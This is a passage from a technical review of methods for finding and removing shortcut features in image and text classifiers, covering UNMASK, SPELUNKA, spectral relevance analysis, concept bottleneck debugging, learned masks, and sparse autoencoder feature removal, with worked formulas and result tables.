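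The score also overstates how well all the methods would work in practice, because the evaluator uses the known answers to choose the best cluster, while a user has to find it among 72. Sorting the clusters by accuracy helps, and on NICO++ this put most of the mismatched clusters near the top.

FACTS finds a correlation in the data that a deliberately weakened network will use, but the user's own network may not rely on it. Domino comes closer to showing whether the user's network does, because it starts from the errors of a normally trained network, but those errors are only indirect evidence.

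WASP, a method from 2024, examines the weights instead. It fine-tunes a classifier on top of a model that represents images and words in the same space, then checks which words the weights for each class have moved towards. If the waterbird weights move towards "lake" or "ocean", the classifier has probably learned the background. Unlike methods based on errors, WASP works even if every waterbird in the data is on water. Because the weights are part of the model, it also comes closer than a search through the data to showing that the model relies on a shortcut. But a word's position in the shared space is only an approximate guide to what the model responds to in an image, so swapping the background is still a more direct test.

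### Proposing and testing patterns in text

UNMASK, which Ravuru and Srivastava released in August 2026, treats correlation and reliance as separate steps. On the CivilComments data, it works as follows:

1. GPT-4o reads batches of comments without their labels and proposes surface patterns. It writes each one as a line of code that returns true or false for any comment, for example by checking for words from a list. This produced 1,695 candidates.
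2. The program removes duplicates. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks that the code matches its description, and GPT-4o rewrites faulty code. This left 223 patterns.
3. The program runs each pattern on labelled comments and tests whether it is associated with a label, correcting for the large number of tests. Patterns that pass must pass again on separate comments. The ten that scored best on strength, frequency and precision go on to the next step.
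4. The program looks at comments that contain the pattern but have the opposite label. If the classifier predicts the associated label more often for these than for comments without the pattern, it may be relying on the pattern.
5. GPT-4o edits the pattern out of real comments. The code confirms that the pattern is gone, and Qwen3-32B judges whether the label still applies. Rejected edits go back for another attempt.
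6. The patterns that pass serve as group labels for retraining the last layer.

The strength of an association in step 3 is an odds ratio. For a pattern b and the toxic label, it is

$$\text{OR} = \frac{P(\text{toxic} \mid b)\,/\,P(\text{harmless} \mid b)}{P(\text{toxic} \mid \text{not } b)\,/\,P(\text{harmless} \mid \text{not } b)}$$

If 60% of comments with the pattern are toxic and 40% of those without it are, the odds ratio is 1.5/0.67, or 2.25. UNMASK requires at least 1.5. Step 5 then compares the classifier's output for each comment xᵢ with its output for the edited version xᵢ′:

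$$\overline{\Delta p} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\,p(\text{toxic} \mid x_i') - p(\text{toxic} \mid x_i)\,\right]$$

A pattern counts as a verified shortcut if the probability falls by more than three percentage points on average and the fall is statistically significant. Steps 1 to 3 concern only the data, step 4 gives indirect evidence about the model, and step 5 measures how much the model relies on the pattern. The table shows the change in percentage points for six of the ten patterns.

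| Pattern | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Insults such as "idiot" and "stupid" | −66.8 | −65.6 |
| Names of ethnic, religious or racial groups | −52.1 | −51.0 |
| Terms for sexual orientation | −49.4 | −47.6 |
| Religious words | −43.0 | −42.6 |
| Frequent use of "you" | −39.7 | −40.1 |
| Interjections | −24.3 | −28.4 |

These numbers overstate what each pattern contributes, because GPT-4o removes all the patterns in a comment together. For example, part of the 49-point drop for sexual orientation may come from deleting an insult in the same comment. In a stricter test that removes one pattern at a time, every pattern except interjections still passed on BERT.

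Insults appear in the table because UNMASK can verify that a model uses a pattern but not that the pattern is spurious. A person still has to separate the insults from the identity terms.

Ravuru and Srivastava argue that step 5 makes this distinction in film reviews. UNMASK found words such as "terrible" and "superb" that were strongly associated with the label, but removing them changed the predictions by less than one point on average. They explain that such words express the sentiment that the label measures. A simpler explanation is that the edits had to preserve the sentiment, so the classifier could still rely on other words. If so, replacing "idiot" in a comment that stays toxic should also change little, yet BERT's score fell by 67 points. Either BERT depends heavily on particular insults, or the edits made the comments milder. A human reviewer judged that 49 of 50 edited comments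 had kept their label, but a comment can become much less abusive without its label changing.

The identity labels in CivilComments show what UNMASK should find. UNMASK's patterns covered six of the eight identity categories, missing "male" and "female". This is a good result for a program without access to the labels, though GPT-4o's training data may well have included discussion of identity terms in toxicity datasets. Well-known shortcuts are therefore a weaker test for tools built on language models than they were for the participants in Adebayo's study.

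The second use is worst-group accuracy after retraining BERT's last layer on groups from different sources. The figures are percentages.

| Source of the groups | Worst group | Average |
|---|---|---|
| None (ERM) | 59.0 | 92.6 |
| Ten single words chosen by word statistics | 64.8 | 90.4 |
| Single words that also pass step 3 | 68.2 | 90.5 |
| GPT-4o's proposals without further tests | 65.1 | 89.7 |
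| UNMASK, nine individually verified patterns | 71.8 | 91.0 |

UNMASK's groups work about as well as the hand-labelled ones, with which Kirichenko and colleagues reached 70.1%. But this is weak evidence that the classifier relies less on identity, because the ten words in the second row are all insults, and grouping by them still produced nearly half of the improvement. All of these methods balance toxic and harmless comments, which makes the classifier flag more comments whatever the patterns are. In the third row, using all ten patterns instead of the nine that passed the stricter test gave 70.7%, a difference smaller than the variation between training runs. This suggests that step 5 is more useful for diagnosis than for accuracy.

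UNMASK can find only shortcuts that a line of code can detect. Code can easily count words, but dialect, topic and tone are spread over a whole comment, so UNMASK would probably miss a shortcut based on African-American English. It is inexpensive to run, with a full run on the MNLI sentence pairs costing less than $10 in language-model fees.

### Associations in image search

A search engine has no labels and no accuracy, so error-based methods can't be applied to it. Parent, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *SPELUNKA*, look for unexpected associations in models such as CLIP when they rank images for a query. A captioning model describes every image, a language model extracts the things and qualities that the captions mention, and a clustering program merges synonyms. SPELUNKA then compares how often an element e appears among the k highest-ranked images and among all images:

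$$\Delta(e) = p_{\text{top-}k}(e) - p_{\text{all}}(e)$$

For the query "person", the model AIMv2 favoured pictures whose captions mentioned an Asian woman (by 19 percentage points), an Asian man (17) or smiling (12). Parent and colleagues repeated the analysis on a second collection of faces to check whether such results were specific to the first. Of the 15 associations they could compare, 14 had the same direction in both collections.

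Captioning models have biases too, but these need not reverse the result. If a captioner mentions an element in a share α of the images that contain it and in a share β of those that don't, the expected difference is

$$\Delta_{\text{observed}}(e) = (\alpha - \beta)\,\Delta_{\text{true}}(e)$$

Suppose 70% of the top images and 50% of all images show a smile, and the captioner mentions smiling in 60% of smiling faces and 5% of the others. Its captions will then mention smiling in 43.5% of the top images and 32.5% of all images. The difference shrinks from 20 points to 11 but keeps its sign. The argument assumes that α and β are the same in the top images as elsewhere. This assumption fails if the captioner shares a bias with the model under test and detects smiles more readily in the faces that model ranks highly.

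Parent and colleagues also use Waterbirds, but their check tests very little. They find that "water", "ocean", "trees" and "forest" are frequent in captions of the test images, which shows only that the captioner mentions backgrounds. The test set contains no correlation between bird and background to discover, because each kind of bird appears equally often on land and water. The check also does not show whether any model relies on the background.

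A different experiment does provide such evidence. The researchers turned a random half of a set of television photographs black and white, then had CLIP rank the whole set for the query "expensive". None of the top 20 was black and white, a result with about a one in a million probability of happening by chance. Because the photographs were chosen at random, the colour change must have lowered their ranking. SPELUNKA reported "black-and-white" as the strongest association. When the researchers removed that concept's direction from the query, black-and-white pictures made up about half of the top results.

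On ordinary photographs, SPELUNKA shows that a model's ranking is associated with an element, but not that the element causes the ranking. People who smile in photographs may also be better lit, and the model might be responding to the lighting. Some associations are legitimate, such as rings in a search for jewelry, so a person has to decide which ones matter.

### Clustering heatmaps when exceptions are scarce

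Most methods for correcting a shortcut need to know which group each example belongs to. For images, spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) tries to recover the groups from heatmaps. It computes a heatmap for every image, connects similar heatmaps in a network, and divides the network into clusters. The similarity of two heatmaps hᵢ and hⱼ can be

$$s_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert h_i - h_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

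where σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. In a set of handwritten zeros of which half were red, this produced two clear clusters, one in which the classifier had used the colour and one in which it had used the shape. A person inspects the clusters and names them, which takes far less work than inspecting every image. SpRAy describes the model and not just the data, though it inherits whatever errors the heatmaps contain. It can also use relevance scores from deeper layers, where features that overlap in the image, such as colour and texture, may be easier to separate.

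Delzer and Bender tested SpRAy and several corrections under much harsher conditions than those in Waterbirds. They used five image datasets, including faces with a watermark, tissue samples from two hospitals, and ovarian follicles whose size correlates with their maturity. All but the follicle set had 800 training images and 200 validation images, and in at least one class the cue was misleading in only 2% of images. The smallest group therefore had eight training images and two validation images.

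They compared group DRO and retraining the last layer with three corrections based on explanations:

- P-ClArC finds the direction of the cue in the network's activations and removes it by projection.
- RR-ClArC finds the same direction and fine-tunes the network with a penalty for sensitivity to it.
- Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) makes small, realistic changes to an image until the classifier changes its prediction. A teacher then judges whether the true class has changed. If only the watermark is different, the altered image joins the training set with its original label.

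The explanation-based corrections generally did better than the other two methods, and CFKD was the most consistent. Scarce data is probably part of the reason. Retraining the last layer requires groups of equal size, so with eight images in the smallest group, it has only 32 training images. CFKD creates new examples of the rare combinations and works even if the original data contains none. It also receives extra information, because the teacher judges the altered images using knowledge of what the label means. In practice, the teacher would be a human expert, who would review pictures instead of labelling groups.

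Every method except CFKD needs group labels, so Delzer and Bender ran each of the others once with the true labels and once with labels from SpRAy. SpRAy worked poorly with complex features and severe imbalance. A watermark always appears in the same corner, but evidence of gender is spread over hair, beard, chin and makeup, so the heatmaps don't form clean clusters. Eight unusual heatmaps among several hundred are also easy to miss. SpRAy is therefore least dependable when the cue is subtle and has few exceptions, which is also when a user is least likely to notice the shortcut without help.

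The shortage of exceptions also made tuning unreliable. With two validation images in a group, measured accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Suppose one setting is truly 80% accurate on the group and another is 60%. If their errors are independent, the worse setting will score at least as high as the better one 54% of the time. Results on Waterbirds don't reveal this difficulty, because its validation set has far more minority images.

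## Models built from named concepts and sparse features, to 2026

A user who finds a shortcut in an ordinary network may still not know how to remove it, because the features that respond to the spurious cue often also help the network classify correctly. Concept bottleneck models and sparse autoencoders are two ways of giving a classifier parts that people can name. Ideally, a user could then switch off the part for the background and keep the parts for the bird.

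### A weight on "ocean"

A concept bottleneck model makes a prediction in two stages. A concept extractor φ first turns the image x into scores for m concepts, such as "seabird beak" or "ocean". An inference layer h, usually a sparse linear layer, then predicts the label from those scores alone:

$$x \;\longrightarrow\; \phi(x) = (c_1, \dots, c_m) \;\longrightarrow\; h(c_1, \dots, c_m) = \hat{y}$$

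The second stage is a sparse decision layer whose inputs are meant to be readable from the start. In the earliest models of this kind, people labelled every concept in every training image. This is expensive, and it misses any shortcut that people haven't thought of. Newer models therefore find concepts without such labels. Post-hoc CBM uses CLIP to score how well each phrase on a long list matches the image. PIP-Net learns groups of similar image patches, and a person looks at the patches to see what they have in common.

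Suppose a Waterbirds model has only two concepts, each scored 0 or 1, and predicts "waterbird" when this sum is positive:

$$s = 1 \cdot \text{seabird beak} + 2 \cdot \text{ocean} - 1.5$$

| Image | Score | Score with "ocean" deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on ocean | 1.5 | −0.5 (wrong) |
| Waterbird in forest | −0.5 (wrong) | −0.5 (wrong) |
| Landbird on ocean | 0.5 (wrong) | −1.5 |
| Landbird in forest | −1.5 | −1.5 |

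The original layer classifies about 95% of the training images correctly, so ordinary training is unlikely to change it much. Anyone who reads the weights can see that the layer relies on "ocean". But deleting that concept makes the model call every bird a landbird, because the constant of −1.5 was set for a score that included it. Changing the constant to −0.5 would fix all four cases, so a model needs retraining after a deletion.

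Removing a concept can also fail because of leakage, where another concept's score includes information other than what it is named for. CLIP compares a phrase with the whole picture, so "gull-like body" may score higher when there is sea behind the bird. If the sea adds 0.3 to that score and the concept has a weight of 2, the background still adds 0.6 to the waterbird score after "ocean" is removed.

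### Flagging, removing and retraining

Users can correct a concept score for a single image, as when a radiologist marks a lesion that the model missed. The same error will return with the next patient, though. Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models Through Removal and Retraining*, wanted corrections that last. Their method, CBDebug, works as follows:

1. A user looks through the model's concepts and flags the spurious ones. The program sets their weights to zero.
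2. The original concept extractor scores every training image for the flagged concepts. These scores take the place of group labels.
3. The program gives each image a weight, so that the flagged concepts no longer predict the label in the weighted data.
4. It alters some of the images that received low weights, without changing their labels. For PIP-Net, it pastes in patches that show flagged concepts. For Post-hoc CBM, it blends the image with a picture of a flagged concept, for example a waterbird on water with some bamboo.
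5. The model trains again on the weighted and altered images.

To compute the weights in step 3, the program makes a copy of the data and shuffles the labels in it, which breaks any link between labels and flagged concepts. It then trains a classifier η to tell shuffled examples from real ones. A waterbird with a high score for "forest" is rare in the real data and common in the shuffled data, so η gives it a high probability of being shuffled. The weight of an image with label yᵢ and flagged scores vᵢ is

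$$u_i = \frac{\eta(y_i, v_i)}{1 - \eta(y_i, v_i)}$$

If η were perfect and the scores recorded the background exactly, this weight would equal P(label) × P(background) / P(label and background). The table compares that ideal weight, calculated from the group sizes, with the average weights Enouen and Galhotra report for one user's flags.

| Group | Training images | Ideal weight | Weight from flags |
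|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 5.2 | 2.9 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 14.7 | 7.1 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The flags identify the right groups, but the weights of the two minority groups are only about half what they should be, so part of the correlation remains after reweighting. The altered images are meant to help with this and to avoid the instability that comes from giving a few images very large weights.

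### Human and automated feedback

Six computer science students flagged concepts for both kinds of model on Waterbirds and on MetaShift, a set of photos of cats and dogs indoors or outdoors. The table shows worst-group accuracy in percent.

| Method | PIP-Net, Waterbirds | PIP-Net, MetaShift | Post-hoc CBM, Waterbirds | Post-hoc CBM, MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 71.9 | 52.4 | 25.8 | 84.5 |
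| Removal only | 74.4 | 55.0 | 13.9 | 73.9 |
| Removal, ordinary retraining | 72.5 | 53.3 | 33.2 | 84.4 |
| Reweighting without altered images | 74.2 | 56.1 | 55.6 | 87.3 |
| CBDebug | 79.4 | 57.3 | 51.9 | 89.3 |

Removal alone helped PIP-Net slightly and made Post-hoc CBM much worse. Enouen and Galhotra attribute the difference to the number of concepts. PIP-Net used 100 to 200, so it had others to rely on, while Post-hoc CBM used only 10 to 30.

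After ordinary retraining, a model can replace a removed shortcut with a related one. In the original Post-hoc CBM, "harbor" and "lake" were among the five most important concepts for waterbirds, and "forest" and "tree" were among those for landbirds. After users removed such concepts and the model was retrained on the same data, "water" and "bamboo" appeared in the top five instead. The full list of concepts includes dozens of kinds of scenery, but users saw only the concepts that the sparse layer was using. The shorter list was easier to read but probably hid the substitutes. With CBDebug, the top five concepts were all parts or colours of birds.

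The concept names may still be misleading. The most important waterbird concepts after CBDebug included "orange wings", "orange eyes" and "orange nape", which hardly describe gulls, terns and albatrosses. The scores presumably respond to some other feature that CLIP matches to these phrases. A user who reads only the names would approve the model without knowing which features it uses.

Enouen and Galhotra repeated the experiment with GPT-3.5 in place of the students, which allowed them to add two datasets. The figures for the skin photographs in ISIC are AUCs multiplied by 100, so 50 is no better than guessing. The other columns show worst-group accuracy for Post-hoc CBM.

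| Method | Waterbirds | MetaShift | CelebA | ISIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 25.8 | 84.5 | 8.7 | 39.3 |
| Removal only | 2.5 | 79.6 | 6.5 | 41.7 |
| Removal, ordinary retraining | 38.0 | 83.0 | 22.2 | 37.7 |
| Reweighting without altered images | 61.9 | 84.1 | 53.3 | 52.6 |
| CBDebug | 58.3 | 87.5 | 51.3 | 58.0 |

GPT-3.5 flagged more concepts than the students did, and its feedback worked about as well. The gains over the original models are large, but several final results are still poor. CBDebug's AUC on ISIC is only a little better than guessing, and its average accuracy on CelebA fell from 76.2% to 68.7%. The results also vary a lot. With human feedback on Waterbirds, Post-hoc CBM's 51.9% has a standard deviation of 16.2 points across the six sessions, so there is no real evidence that altering images helped or hurt that model.

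Models built from readable concepts were less accurate at first. On Waterbirds, Post-hoc CBM had an average accuracy of only 63.5%, compared with 92.3% for PIP-Net. The vocabulary also matters. Enouen and Galhotra had to add several hundred bird descriptions to a general list of phrases because no phrase on it separated waterbirds from landbirds well.

The students' instructions also explained shortcuts with the example of wolves and snow, and stated that some of the listed phrases might be spurious. This made their task much easier than the one Adebayo's uninformed participants faced. Even so, pairs of students who reviewed the same Post-hoc CBM for Waterbirds agreed on only 51% of its concepts. For PIP-Net, where they looked at pictures instead of phrases, they agreed on 98%.

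A flag in CBDebug applies to the whole task. This suits backgrounds better than identity terms, because a toxicity model needs identity terms to recognise the target of an insult. For identity terms, it would make more sense to leave the flagged concept in the model and use the flag only to weight the comments.

### Masks learned from the labels alone

AIM needs neither feedback nor names. In 2025, Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, in *AIM*, added small masking networks to an image classifier. At several stages of the classifier, a masking network decides for each location whether to keep its features or set them to zero, and the final prediction uses only what remains. The masking networks learn from the ordinary classification loss. On datasets with planted backgrounds, the researchers added a penalty on the kept area:

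$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mask}} = (r - \tau)^2$$

Here r is the share of locations that a mask keeps, and τ is a target that starts at 100% and falls during training to 25% or 35%. Alshami and colleagues conjecture that a network limited to fewer regions will keep the ones that generalise best.

On Waterbirds with the usual 95% correlation between bird and background, the best version of AIM raised worst-group accuracy from 81.6% to 92.7%, about what retraining the last layer achieves with group labels. When the background always matched the bird in training, worst-group accuracy rose from 39.6% to 78.1%. Accuracy rose from 59.5% to 77.4% on TravelingBirds and did not fall on a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

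The reason for the gains is less clear. When the background always matches the bird, the labels don't favour keeping the bird over the ocean. Likely explanations for keeping the bird are the ImageNet pretraining and the limit on area, which suits compact objects better than scenery.

Alshami and colleagues also measured the share of each heatmap that falls on the bird. With one version of AIM, this share stayed at 57.2% on the fully correlated data while worst-group accuracy rose from 39.6% to 77.1%. On the 95% data, the same version was nine points more accurate than the original network, but the share on the bird fell from 68.3% to 63.0%. Either the heatmaps are inaccurate or better focus on the bird isn't the main cause of the improvement.

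The claim that AIM's masks show exactly what causes a prediction is too strong, because in a convolutional network the features at one location also contain information from the surrounding area. A kept location on the bird may still contain information about the ocean. The masks also give the user nothing to edit, so if a mask selects the background, the user can only fix it by changing the training.

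### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) looks for the named parts inside a model that already exists. It is a separate, small network that rewrites the model's internal activations x as a few active features h from a large dictionary, and then tries to rebuild x from them. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, give the standard form:

$$h = \text{ReLU}(W_E x + b_E), \qquad \hat{x} = W_D h + b_D, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert h \rVert_1$$

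ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The first part of the loss is the reconstruction error, and the second is an L1 penalty on the features, the same kind that makes decision layers sparse. Suppose two active features with a total strength of 3 rebuild an activation with an error of 0.1, while a single feature with a strength of 2 leaves an error of 0.5. If the penalty weight λ is 0.1, the losses are 0.4 and 0.7, so training favours two features. If λ is 1, the losses are 3.1 and 2.5, so training favours the single feature despite its larger error.

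To label a feature, a person or a language model reads the passages that activate it most and writes a description. To switch off feature j, researchers subtract its contribution from the activation:

$$x' = x - h_j\, d_j$$

where d_j is the feature's column in W_D. Everything else in x stays the same, including whatever the autoencoder failed to rebuild.

The sparsity penalty can also make a sensible label wrong, through an effect called feature absorption. Every pig is a mammal, so a text about pigs should activate both a "pig" feature and a "mammal" feature. But the penalty is lower if the "pig" feature includes the mammal information and the other feature activates only for mammals except pigs. Someone who reads the second feature's top passages would probably label it "mammal" and miss the exception. Similarly, switching off a feature labelled "female" might leave the gender information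 in a separate feature for "actress".

### Removing gender from a job classifier

The best-known success with this approach is *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024). The researchers trained a linear classifier on top of Pythia-70M, a very small language model, using only male professors and female nurses from Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies. Gender therefore predicted profession perfectly, and the classifier could fit the labels by learning either one.

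The SHIFT method first estimates how much the classifier's loss would change if each SAE feature were set to zero, using gradients because testing every feature separately would take too long. It keeps the features with large effects, in this case 67 from different parts of the model. A person reads the passages that activate each feature and decides whether the feature is relevant to the profession. SHIFT then switches off the irrelevant features and can retrain the classifier on the same biased data.

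Marks and colleagues judged 55 of the 67 features irrelevant, many of them related to gendered language. The table shows percent accuracy on a balanced set of male and female professors and nurses. The gender column shows how often the predictions match the person's gender, so 50 is ideal.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 |
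| 55 features off, chosen by reading | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| The same, then retrained | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| 55 features off, chosen with gender labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| 55 neurons off, chosen with gender labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

Most impressively, the retrained classifier hardly used gender, even though gender still perfectly predicted the label in the training data, so little usable gender information can have been left. In Post-hoc CBM, by contrast, ordinary retraining produced a classifier that relied on other words for the same scenery. Marks and colleagues couldn't interpret individual neurons well enough to choose among them, and switching off the 55 neurons selected using gender labels worked much less well than switching off sparse features.

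They present SHIFT as a way to remove cues that nobody has identified in advance. Their experiment doesn't test this, because they judged the features themselves and knew that gender was the planted cue. The autoencoders also failed to capture between 1% and 15% of the variation in the activations. Nobody can interpret that remainder, so inspection would miss a shortcut in it. Removing the part of the remainder in the residual stream severely disrupted the model in a separate grammar test.

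Other researchers have repeated the gender test with different tools. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) reports less dependence on gender with autoencoders specialised for rare concepts, but it used labels from the balanced set to choose the features, and SHIFT was designed to work without those labels. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) fits a sparse linear classifier directly to the SAE features, much as Wong and colleagues did with deep features, and a person then zeroes the features related to gender. On three language models, this method matched or exceeded SHIFT's worst-group accuracy, with fewer features to read and much less computing time.

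### How much a few features remove

Karvonen and colleagues turned SHIFT into an automatic test, called spurious correlation removal, and applied it to more than 200 autoencoders. The test trains a linear classifier on biased data, switches off the k features most closely tied to the spurious cue, and measures accuracy on balanced data without retraining. The score is the share of the lost accuracy that comes back:

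$$\text{score} = \frac{A_{\text{features off}} - A_{\text{biased}}}{A_{\text{unbiased}} - A_{\text{biased}}}$$

*Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) explains that a score of 1 means all the lost accuracy returns and 0 means none does. The profession accuracies in the table above give SHIFT a score of about 0.86 before retraining. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) measured scores of only 0.17 with ten features turned off and 0.35 with 500 turned off for a widely used autoencoder with 65,000 features, trained on one layer of Google's Gemma-2-2B.

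The two results aren't directly comparable, because SHIFT edited many parts of a much smaller model and people chose the features. Still, finding ten gender features in a large dictionary and switching them off may not remove the shortcut.

Split features are a likely reason. As a dictionary grows, a broad feature tends to split into narrower ones, such as separate features for "she", women's first names and women's colleges. Each may be easier to label, but a user has to find them all. Karvonen and colleagues found that for most designs, larger dictionaries rebuilt the activations more accurately and had more interpretable features, but switching off a given number of features removed less of the spurious correlation. The exception was the Matryoshka design, which learns broad and narrow features at the same time. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that merging the dictionaries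 of eight separately trained autoencoders also made removal worse. It suggests the same explanation, that the merged dictionary probably held more gender features than the 20 that the test switches off.

Much of this evidence depends on a score that has turned out to be unreliable. Chanin tested it on artificial activations built from a known list of features, so he could construct a perfect dictionary. With ten features switched off, 11 of 35 trained autoencoders scored higher than the perfect one. The score still tended to be higher for better dictionaries at that setting, with a rank correlation of 0.65, but with 500 features switched off the correlation was −0.64. On a real language model, the score with 500 features switched off fell as training went on, which would imply that an untrained autoencoder is better. The evidence that features split doesn't depend only on this score, because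 absorption also got worse in larger dictionaries, but the exact rankings of designs are not very reliable.

An autoencoder can also reconstruct activations well without learning the true features, as one type did with artificial activations in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's *SynthSAEBench* (2026). According to work that Chanin cites, two autoencoders trained on the same data from different starting points share only about 30% of their features. A label such as "female" may therefore describe one autoencoder's dictionary more than the model whose activations it was trained on.

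### Plain linear probes and Waterbirds

If SAE features separate concepts well, a classifier built on a few of them should do better with scarce or misleading data than one built on the raw activations. In 2025 Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues tested this with scarce data, wrong labels and test inputs that differed from the training inputs. According to Chanin's summary, plain logistic regression on the activations did better in all these settings. Google DeepMind's interpretability team got a similar result on a safety-related task that year and gave its SAE work a lower priority. SAE features could still help people find a shortcut, since a plain linear probe has no readable parts, but classifiers built on them appear to be less accurate.

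Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, tested feature removal on Waterbirds. CLIP classified the birds from their names, without training on the task. The researchers trained autoencoders with 49,152 features on each layer of CLIP. They then switched off the features that were more active when the cue was present, and chose the cut-off on validation data.

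Worst-group accuracy rose from 22.4% to 24.6% in the best layer and didn't change in seven of the twelve layers. These percentages are consistent with a group of 642 images, so the gain is 14 images. When the researchers accepted a loss of up to four points in the other groups, worst-group accuracy reached 36.6%. On CelebA, with gender as the label and blond hair as the cue, worst-group accuracy rose from 77.8% to 81.1%, or to 86.7% when they allowed the same loss.

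Joseph and colleagues suggest that diffuse cues such as backgrounds become entangled with other features in later layers. This could explain why removing features worked best in an early layer on Waterbirds, but not why it helped so little even there. The reason may be that their rule, as stated, selects features that respond more to water than to land, although their illustrations show features for both. Switching off only water features would probably do little to help CLIP classify a waterbird in a forest. CLIP may also misclassify these birds partly for other reasons, such as the unnatural look of the pasted images.

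The same approach worked much better against written text, a more clearly defined cue. CLIP often misclassifies an object if someone writes another object's name on the picture. Switching off about 1% of the features in the last layer raised accuracy on one set of such pictures from 54% to 79% and lowered accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures by 0.7 points.

A simpler change to a linear probe produced a larger gain on Waterbirds. Holstege and colleagues whitened the features first, which raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 points, and by 23.6 points compared with standardising them. The starting models differ, so this result isn't directly comparable with Joseph's, but someone who only wants a more robust classifier may not need a dictionary.

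### Removing the cue from the input

Schnake, Schöppenthau and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries*, move the dictionary from the model's activations to the input. Their method, DictXAI, writes an image x as a sparse sum of K known patterns d_j, such as edges or pen strokes, plus a remainder d₀:

$$x = d_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{K} \alpha_j d_j$$

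Because the remainder makes the sum exact, the model's prediction stays the same, and the usual explanation methods can divide that prediction among the patterns. If one of the patterns is a shortcut, the user subtracts it from the input. Schnake and colleagues argue that the shortcut then can't re-emerge through another part of the model, which can happen when a user deletes an internal feature instead. The same dictionary also works for different models, which makes their shortcuts easier to compare.

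The patterns have to be simple enough to define in advance or learn from the data. On handwritten digits, 800 learned strokes rebuilt the images with about half the error of roughly 10,000 patterns defined by a formula, but the learned strokes lack the formula's explicit labels for angle and size. A dictionary of such patterns could represent a watermark or a coloured border with a single entry, but an ocean would need many entries, some of which would also appear in the bird's feathers. Any part of the ocean that the dictionary doesn't cover would stay in the remainder, where the model can still use it.
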